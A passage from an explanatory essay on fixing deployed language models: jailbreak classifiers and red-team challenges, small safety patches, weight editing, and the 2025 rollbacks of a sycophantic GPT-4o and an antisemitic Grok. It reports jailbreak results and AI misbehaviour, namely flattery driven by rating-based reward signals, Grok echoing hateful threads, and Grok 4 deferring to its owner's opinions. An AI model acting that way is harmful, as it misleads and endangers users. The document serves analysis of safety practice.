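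The newer half contained the attacks red-teamers had since come up with, which represent future attacks better than alterations chosen by the defenders. But both halves came from the same research project, so many of the later prompts may have resembled earlier ones. The red-teamers also wrote the later prompts without having attacked the retrained classifier.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took another one to two hours, and deploying it could add days. Anthropic estimated that it could often complete this kind of fix in one to ten days, while an attack that needed a new type of defence would take weeks or months. The retraining is therefore much faster than the three-day repair of Python's dataclass, but the whole process may not be.

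The repair also caused the classifier to wrongly block 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%, or about one more question in every 28. Biologists would notice the increase, but it might not show up in a test on everyday conversations. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples from advanced biology would probably help, which is the same remedy as training on near misses.

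### Why Anthropic thought days would be fast enough

Anthropic based its case for rapid response on the assumption that somebody using a model to make a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for only a few days would then be of limited use. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

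At the upper end of that estimate, a working jailbreak would be available on 73 days a year, and somebody could ask dozens of questions in a single day. The argument therefore depends on that person needing to come back for more help as problems arise. Anthropic thinks this is much more likely, but it acknowledges that somebody might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

Anthropic also expected its defences to improve with each repair, because it had found that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely new ones. That would be a considerable advantage over software, where fixing one bug rarely fixes an unrelated one. This training would not help against attacks that bypass the classifiers, and the company expects some future attacks to do so.

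### Better filters before the first attack

Rapid response needs a good guard to start with, or new jailbreaks will appear faster than the developer can block them. Anthropic calls its guards constitutional classifiers. The company lists prohibited, borderline and permitted uses, has language models generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. This method is much like writing variants of a failure, but it starts from rules, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a report.

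According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version did about as well in automated tests while increasing refusals by only 0.38%.

Anthropic also held a public challenge asking people to bypass classifiers for chemical weapons content. Of the 339 participants who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers were less detailed than an unprotected model's. However, participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed, so the comparison probably understates how much detail they could have obtained.

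The version Anthropic announced in 2026 has two stages, so that the classifier that needs more computing doesn't have to examine everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold reduction in computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model.

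Outside testers have jailbroken other systems much faster. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These results don't contradict Anthropic's red-teaming, which tested a different system. But a developer that plans its repairs assuming each new jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours could be badly wrong.

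For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more refusals in return for better protection, whereas Peng and colleagues had adjusted their threshold to keep refusals steady. Anthropic gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a larger safety margin than it gave those of its other models. According to SecurityBrief UK, the classifiers may block a harmless prompt if they don't clearly identify it as safe. Anthropic says the classifiers may change as it gets feedback and sees how they behave in use.

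Even a very good classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, so retraining it has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms the company used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

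### The pause in November 2026

Anthropic still listed rapid response among its ASL-3 safeguards in a February 2026 risk report. By the end of November, however, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it ran more tests and strengthened its monitoring.

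The pause on releases is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In principle, the company could have released the finished models and improved the classifiers as people reported jailbreaks. Its decision to hold the models back is consistent with the limits that Peng and colleagues described, since a more capable model can do more harm before anyone blocks an attack.

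Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect models already on the market. These include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks before the essay. Anthropic still has to find and block new jailbreaks in these models while people are using them.

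## Patches as small add-on files and direct edits to weights

Customers who run a model on their own machines normally download a whole new checkpoint to get a fix, which is about 13 GB for a model with seven billion weights. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed sending those customers a 4.71 MB file instead, which they attach to the model they already have. The method, called safety policy patching, is meant to fix toxic, biased or dangerous answers between major releases, and customers can detach the file if they dislike the result.

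### Fifty vectors in front of the user's message

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Arif and colleagues put 50 extra vectors in front of the user's message. The model processes them like the first 50 tokens of the conversation, although they needn't match any real words. They work much like a system prompt, except that training can adjust them a little at a time and nobody can read them.

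The patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's seven billion weights. Training changes only the patch and leaves those weights fixed.

Training also needs a reference model, one that already behaves better than the model with the fault. In the first stage, the patched model learns to imitate the reference model's answers. If x is a prompt, P is the patch and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference model's answer, training lowers

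L₁(P) = −Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the patched model gives each token of that answer. This is the ordinary training loss, except that only P can change.

The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer, a, comes from the reference model, and the rejected answer, b, comes from the unpatched model. The loss for one pair is

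L₂(P) = −log σ(β × [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))])

where p is an answer's probability with the patch and p₀ its probability without. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. If the patch changed nothing, the bracket would be zero and the loss 0.69. If it made the preferred answer 100 times as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss would fall to 0.34.

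Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone left the model nearly as toxic as before, and DPO alone made it less toxic but much less fluent. Training also worked better when it started with the vectors for a short written safety instruction, with 82% of prompts producing no toxic answer, compared with 34% when it started with random numbers.

### Toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests

Arif and colleagues tested the patches on three kinds of fault. For toxicity, they used 120 prompts known to provoke offensive text and generated 25 answers to each. For gender bias, they counted sentences with words such as "he" or "she" in answers to prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex. For harmful requests, they used 320 prompts from a standard benchmark and assessed the answers with a guard classifier. They also tried simply adding a written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses."

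| Measure | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Patched | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic answer | Llama 2 (7B) | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama 3 (8B) | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya 23 (8B) | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama 2 (7B) | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna (13B) | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
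| Harmful requests that succeeded | Llama 3 (8B) | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral (7B) | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

The patches did far better than written instructions. The toxicity patches also worked on a different set of prompts, where the share of prompts that got a toxic answer from Llama 2 fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. The size of the effect is less certain, since the patched Llama 2's toxic rate is 12.5% in the table, 18.3% in the run that also tested general knowledge, and 43% in an experiment on combining patches. All three are well below the unpatched rates, which were above 90%.

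The gender results are weaker than they look. Gendered words disappeared from the larger Vicuna model's answers, but the researchers' measure of how unevenly it divided next-token probability between male and female words barely moved, from 0.45 to 0.43. In two examples from the smaller Vicuna, one prompt began with a friend who likes grey and the other with a friend who likes collecting. The patched model no longer assigned the friend a sex, but it continued both prompts with the same sentences about someone "very social and outgoing" who enjoys travelling, so its answers no longer reflected what the prompts said.

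The zeros for harmful requests also need to be read with caution. The patched models resisted three kinds of jailbreak that had worked every time on the unpatched ones, although one of the attackers had only five attempts per request. But Arif and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so the patched models may refuse harmless requests too. The unpatched models were also unusual, because the researchers had first fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions in a way that left them overly compliant. Restoring refusals may be easier than teaching a model to recognise a danger it has never learned about.

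### Comparison with LoRA adapters

The usual way to make a small update is a LoRA adapter. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. Instead of retraining a matrix W, the developer leaves it fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W(new) = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072. Git-Theta's compact updates are of this general kind.

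Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2 on the same toxicity data. The unpatched model's worst answer to each prompt scored about 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million numbers reduced this average to 0.21, and the patch, with 0.2 million, reduced it to 0.24. Training took 2.3 hours for the adapter and 1.7 for the patch. The adapter slowed the model's answers by 24% and the patch by 2.5%. A developer can avoid the adapter's delay by permanently adding BA to W, but then the update is no longer a separate file that customers can remove.

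The patch and the LoRA adapter differ little in safety, so the main reason to prefer the patch is convenience. It only adds to the model's input, while the adapter has to fit into the model's internal layers.

The researchers also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama 2's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama 3's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya 23's score fell further, from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 66% to 52%. Under Raffel's proposed version numbers, the Llama patches might qualify as patch releases, but the Aya patch clearly would not.

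### How far the software analogy holds

Like a software patch, a patch of this kind is small, quick to install and easy to remove. It also partly solves the rollback problem, because a customer can drop one fix without returning to an old checkpoint. But somebody who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers can leave the file out.

A bigger difference is that Arif and colleagues' patch requires a safer model to already exist. Zijlstra could fix the dataclass bug without already having a correct version of the new code. The patch itself takes only 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, but the reference model for Llama 2 took about 96 processor-hours to train. If no available model handles a new fault correctly, the developer has to get the right answers another way, such as having people write them.

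The reference model can come from a different family, though. Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 8.3% when patched with answers from Aya 23, compared with 18.3% when patched with answers from a safer Llama 2. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so a company could use one good model to write patches for several older ones.

Software users also expect to install many patches at once. The paper concludes that placing patches one after another is enough to combine them, but in its own experiments on Llama 2, adding training against gender bias weakened the toxicity patch. The toxicity patch alone left a toxic rate of 43%. When the researchers averaged it with a gender-bias patch, the rate returned to 100%. When they kept the toxicity patch fixed and trained a bias patch to go alongside it, the rate was 83%. Retraining the same 50 vectors on bias, with old toxicity examples mixed in, worked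 best, but the rate still rose to 58%.

Adding a third patch, for harmful requests, made the patches combine less well. Training the patches one after another in a stack produced a model that handled every harmful request safely but had a toxic rate of 93%. With the three patches averaged, the model handled only 8% of harmful requests safely, slightly fewer than with no patch. A customer who installed a fix for dangerous requests could therefore lose most of an earlier fix for toxicity. A developer would have to test every combination that customers might install, or release one combined patch and retrain it for each new fault.

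### Hotfixes for models that write code

Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, tried small updates on a problem with a clearer right answer. Models that write code learn from public programs, including bugs that programmers have since fixed. To correct this, Yang and Lo wanted a "hotfix", software developers' term for a quick and often temporary repair to an urgent problem. They trained two sizes of an open model called CodeGen on 80% of a collection of 16,899 one-line bugs with their corrections, and kept 10% for the final test.

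The researchers gave the model the code leading up to each bug and counted how often it wrote the old faulty line or the corrected one. The smaller model originally wrote 2,943 faulty lines and 1,829 corrected ones. Adding a comment that described the correct line changed these counts only to 2,720 and 2,069, and to write such a comment, the user must already know what the line should do. A LoRA adapter reduced the faulty lines to 1,639 and raised the corrected ones to 3,811. Most of the model's attempts still matched neither version.

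The training rewarded the tokens that programmers had added and penalised those they had deleted. When Yang and Lo used only the penalty, the model wrote neither the faulty lines nor the corrected ones, because it could no longer produce meaningful code.

To limit side effects, Yang and Lo added a further penalty for changing the model's predictions on code that the fix hadn't touched. After the hotfix, the share of 164 test programming problems solved fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the smaller model and from 32.9% to 31.1% for the larger one. They report that the difference isn't statistically significant, but it is only two or three problems for each model, and a test this small could easily miss a real loss. Both models also became noticeably worse at predicting text sampled from a larger CodeGen model, which suggests that the hotfix affected more than the faulty lines.

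The best result came from a simpler task. The models sometimes reproduced email addresses from their training data, so Yang and Lo trained the smaller one on 640 examples in which a placeholder replaced the address. Training took five minutes on one graphics processor, and the number of addresses in 20,000 outputs fell from about 1,700 to about 12. Always making the same replacement is probably much easier to learn than the correct version of thousands of different lines.

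### Editing one fact in the weights

The smallest possible repair would be to find the weights responsible for one mistake and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, they edited OpenAI's GPT-2 XL so that it placed Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers first looked for where in that stack it retrieves such a fact. They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the internal states each layer produced. They then ran it again but added random noise to the name, which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the original run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state must have carried information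 about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from a part of the layer called the MLP.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in that part as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and Wk is the information that the model retrieves about it. To insert a new fact, ROME calculates the key k* for "Space Needle" and searches for a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix in one step:

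W(new) = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*, so the model retrieves the new information. The matrix C, calculated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes the keys that ordinary text produces and helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts.

A simplified case shows how an edit can spread. If we leave out C and assume every key has length 1, the information retrieved for another key k changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by the overlap between k* and k. If the overlap is zero, nothing changes. If the key for another Seattle landmark has an overlap of 0.3, the information retrieved for it shifts by 30% of the full edit, and the model might start to place that landmark in Paris as well.

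Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed the model's answer to the new one, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

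### Ripple effects

Suppose the Space Needle had moved to Paris. The model should then give Paris as its location however the user phrases the question. It should also say that the tower is in France and that visitors pay in euros. The tower's height and the location of Seattle's Pike Place Market should stay the same. An edit that changes only the first answer makes the model's answers inconsistent, and one that changes the market's location in those answers introduces a new error.

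*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged performed best. This weakens the case for weight editing, because a developer can add a sentence to a system prompt in minutes. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the logical consequences of an edit as the hardest kind of ripple effect to get right.

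Scores on RippleEdits can also mislead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that they cover only edits that worked. In its own tests, between 18 and 99 out of 100 edits worked, so a method that failed on most edits could still score well on the rest.

ROME edits a fact in only one direction. A developer who edits "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has to make a separate edit to change which landmark the model names when a sentence starts with Seattle. The model may also generate false details that fit the new fact. After the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine.

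It is also uncertain whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where this kind of tracing locates facts and where editing works.

This limits what editing could do about harmful output. A developer could try to insert the fact that mixing bleach and acid releases chlorine gas. But the hardware shop's customer asked about mould and limescale and mentioned neither chemical. To give a safe answer, the model would have to infer that the two products it was about to recommend could react this way, and editing handles logical consequences of this kind worst. Other faults, such as flattery or a tendency to refuse too much, aren't facts about a particular subject, so ROME can't correct them by editing a fact.

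### Damage after many edits

ROME makes one edit at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a successor, MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. MEMIT solves for one change that fits all the new facts while disturbing the old ones as little as possible, and spreads it over several layers.

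The researchers inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, in about seven and a half hours. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one for 98.9% of the facts, and for 88.6% of reworded prompts. Its success on similar subjects, where the answers should have stayed the same, fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When ROME made the same edits one after another, its results began to deteriorate at 32 edits and were no better than chance on all three measures by 10,000.

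MEMIT's advantage is smaller when the edits arrive one by one, as bug reports do. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made successive edits with ROME and MEMIT. Each edit slightly affected other facts in the model, and after gradual forgetting the model broke down abruptly. With ROME, a single edit could cause the breakdown. Models edited with MEMIT lasted much longer but still degraded gradually.

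Later methods have reduced the damage by keeping edits apart from the original weights. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes copies of one of the model's weight matrices and edits those. For each question, the system selects either an edited copy or the original. It also checks the edits periodically, deletes the copy with the most errors and retrains on the questions whose edits failed. The paper's comparison includes GRACE, an earlier method that stores edits in an external memory. The table shows the paper's results for Llama 3 on factual questions: the percentages of edited questions answered correctly, of rewordings answered correctly, and of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

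| Method | After 1 edit: edited / reworded / unrelated | After 1,000 edits: edited / reworded / unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 / 80 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| MEMIT, in bulk | 84 / 81 / 99 | 63 / 63 / 62 |
| GRACE | 97 / 36 / 100 | 93 / 8 / 100 |
| REPAIR | 94 / 92 / 100 | 68 / 65 / 89 |

GRACE leaves unrelated answers almost entirely unchanged, but its edits work for little more than the exact wording of each question. REPAIR has the best balance, but after 1,000 edits, about a third of them fail and 11% of unrelated answers have changed. Accuracy on MMLU had already fallen from 65.9% to 63.3% after 100 edits. That is a larger loss than Arif and colleagues' patch caused in either Llama model, though Wang and colleagues call it a slight change.

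Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the relevant edits for each question. *LOKI* (2026) instead writes the edits into the existing weights, so the model needs no additional memory. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds preference training to editing and reports that edits carry over better to related questions, even after 5,000 edits, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

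An edit inside the weights is also harder to remove than a separate file. A developer who has recorded a ROME edit can subtract it, but later edits were calculated with that change in place and may not work properly without it. Somebody who downloads the model may not know it was edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) therefore looks for the patterns that ROME leaves in a matrix, which can help identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed.

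## Two bad updates withdrawn: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

A developer with no repair ready can withdraw the update that caused the problem, as two companies did in 2025. OpenAI restored an older checkpoint after ChatGPT began flattering its users. xAI (later SpaceXAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence) switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after Grok praised Hitler. The company then deleted the instructions it blamed.

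### Five days of flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. By Friday every user had it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, since many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

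Staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

So some users had the bad version for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published that statement once the rollback was complete, while it was still testing new fixes. It did not yet have a retrained model that kept the update's improvements without the flattery.

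### How several improvements may have produced the fault

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. To make such an update, staff often test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them in a single model and then test the result. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

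Reinforcement learning usually combines several weighted reward signals into one score, and changes that are good individually can be bad in combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan and the main reward signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one. Two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 1 point, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With both, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and training makes flattery more likely.

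OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people also press it when an answer agrees with them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

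The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The explanation is plausible but less certain than the diagnosis of the dataclass bug, where anyone could run the three lines and see the error.

### Four checks and a launch decision

OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | What happened in April |
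|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, run without live users | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but no test used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Expert trials, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its manner | Some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | They did not stop the launch; sycophancy was not among the faults that could block one |
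| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the new version |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results. This is a good way to learn which version people prefer. But the new reward signal had trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, which the A/B test also counted. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but was only weak evidence that the answers were good for people.

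The averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. If an update pleased five more users in every hundred and encouraged one in a thousand to do something rash, its ratings would still rise. And such harm takes time to appear. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A staged release would have caught the fault behind the CrowdStrike outage early, because a crashed computer is obvious and unwelcome. OpenAI did try its update on a small group first, but users don't usually complain about being flattered.

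The only warning came from the expert testers, and it was vague. Some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to launch it even though a few people felt uneasy, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model. That is easier to see in hindsight. A company would release very few updates if it stopped every one whose tone a tester disliked.

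Delaying the update would have done little harm, since users already had a working model, and the testers' unease gave OpenAI something to look for. Staff could have shown the model the same weak essay many times, presenting it as the user's own work in half the conversations and as a stranger's in the other half. If the model praised the essay much more when it was the user's, staff would have had a measurement of flattery rather than only the testers' impressions. This test uses CheckList's method of changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and it would probably have taken a day at most.

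### Sixteen hours of Grok

On 4 July 2025, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. Four days later, Grok was replying to people on X with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), which members of both parties in the US Congress signed.

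xAI gave its explanation late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some software that prepares each post before it reaches the language model. By mistake, the update brought back a set of about a dozen old instructions that the company had stopped using. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. xAI said that the language model itself had not changed, and that its other services were unaffected.

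The engineers then looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. If removing an instruction stops the harmful replies, that instruction probably contributed to them. xAI blamed three instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore wrote hateful replies in threads that were already full of hatred.

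xAI deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding software. It also reran simulations of the posts and threads that had set Grok off, added monitoring and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

Copying the tone of a thread explains hateful replies to hateful posts better than it explains the Nazi references that, Engadget reports, Grok sometimes made without any prompting. At about the same time, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI also removed a permission to make politically incorrect statements from the instructions for Grok 3, the model then in use. An outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from each deletion. The simulations xAI described tested the repair on the posts that had caused the trouble, and the company gave no results for new posts.

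Grok had also caused a scandal in May, when it questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked what those checks were, and whether xAI had followed a different testing process for its July update.

A rule about editing the prompt might not have applied to the July fault, because the old instructions came back through a software update. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it used staged release for its programs but not for its rule files. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders only if the published text includes everything the software adds before the model reads it. It would be safer to record the complete text that reaches the model and test the model with that.

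### A second set of instructions for Grok 4

Within days, xAI also changed the prompt of a newer model, Grok 4, for different reasons. Users had found that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, but it did not look for his views when asked about the best kind of mango.

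Grok 4 had no instruction to consult Musk. Willison thought the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and treated his views as a guide to its own. xAI gave much the same explanation. On 13 July the company added a note to the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it announced a new instruction for Grok to give its own analysis and not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

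The other fault was a consequence of the first incident. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the joke about MechaHitler. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The company later added "even when asked" to that instruction, according to Willison (2025). The first wording probably did not cover users who told Grok to search anyway.

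xAI did not relax the rules or tighten them in every respect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that Grok 4's prompt still told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI had just removed a similar permission from Grok 3. Perhaps it thought the wording harmless in a better model, or perhaps the two prompts had simply drifted apart.

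### Deleting instructions and restoring a model

xAI attributed Grok's behaviour on X to a piece of text. Engineers could read it, delete lines and see what happened, much as Zijlstra could with the dataclass code. OpenAI couldn't do this because the flattery was in ChatGPT's weights. To remove it without losing the rest of the update, the company would have had to correct the reward signals, train again and test the result.

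The difference is smaller than it looks, though. The three instructions that xAI blamed were crude, but none of them mentioned Jews or Hitler. A better-trained model would match the tone of a thread about football and still refuse to join in with one that praised genocide. Deleting the instructions removed the trigger but left the weights unchanged, so other text with a similar effect might cause the same behaviour. With Grok 4, xAI openly treated the new prompt as a stopgap until it could fix the model.

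An advantage of rollback is that the developer doesn't need to understand the fault first. OpenAI began restoring the old version several days before it published its theory about the reward signals. It only had to know that the old version behaved better and have a copy ready.

But the rollback also removed the rest of the update, and it left the training process unchanged. If OpenAI had combined the same reward signals in the same proportions for its next version, it would probably have produced another overly flattering model.

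The older version may have had some of the same fault. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. The company called the restored version "more balanced", but did not give a sycophancy score for either version in its two statements. Users could tell that the worst of the flattery had gone, but not how much remained.

A rollback also can't undo the effects of what a model has already written. The MechaHitler posts had become a widespread joke online, and Grok 4 found that joke on the web after xAI had deleted the faulty instructions. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of ChatGPT doesn't reverse what a user has already done on bad advice.

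xAI had another option that suited its situation better than OpenAI's. It could switch off Grok's replies on X, and people could still use the model elsewhere. If OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT over that weekend, it would have stopped the flattery at once, but hundreds of millions of people would have lost a tool that still worked for most purposes. Changing the system prompt on Sunday night was a sensible compromise, because it gave people some protection while the slower rollback went ahead.

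None of this works for a model that people have downloaded. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, he wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to the way it approves updates:

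- faults in behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and problems of personality, could block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good;
- tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process, along with better offline tests and A/B tests;
- expert trials would count for more in the final decision;
- some updates would go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase;
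- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest progress is in the last of these. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance, because it expected people to notice little difference, and it explained too little in the release notes about what had changed. It now publishes safety results even for modest updates. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models and includes tests of deception, mental health conversations with simulated users, and performance in cases that real users had flagged.

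In its safety document for GPT-5.2, OpenAI also disclosed that the version without extended reasoning did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks. Some of the difference came from grading errors, but the rest appeared to be a real loss of resistance to certain requests for help with illegal activity. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate the problem for future updates. By disclosing the regression, it kept its promise to explain limitations. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, since it still did better than a version from October 2025.

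The promise about sycophancy tests is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucination, deceiving users and obeying restrictions, but no heading in those chapters mentions sycophancy. The mental health tests may cover part of it, and OpenAI may run other tests that it doesn't publish. The company never firmly committed to the alpha phase, which it planned only for "some cases". Outsiders also can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives the expert testers' opinions.

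### The update that OpenAI didn't ship

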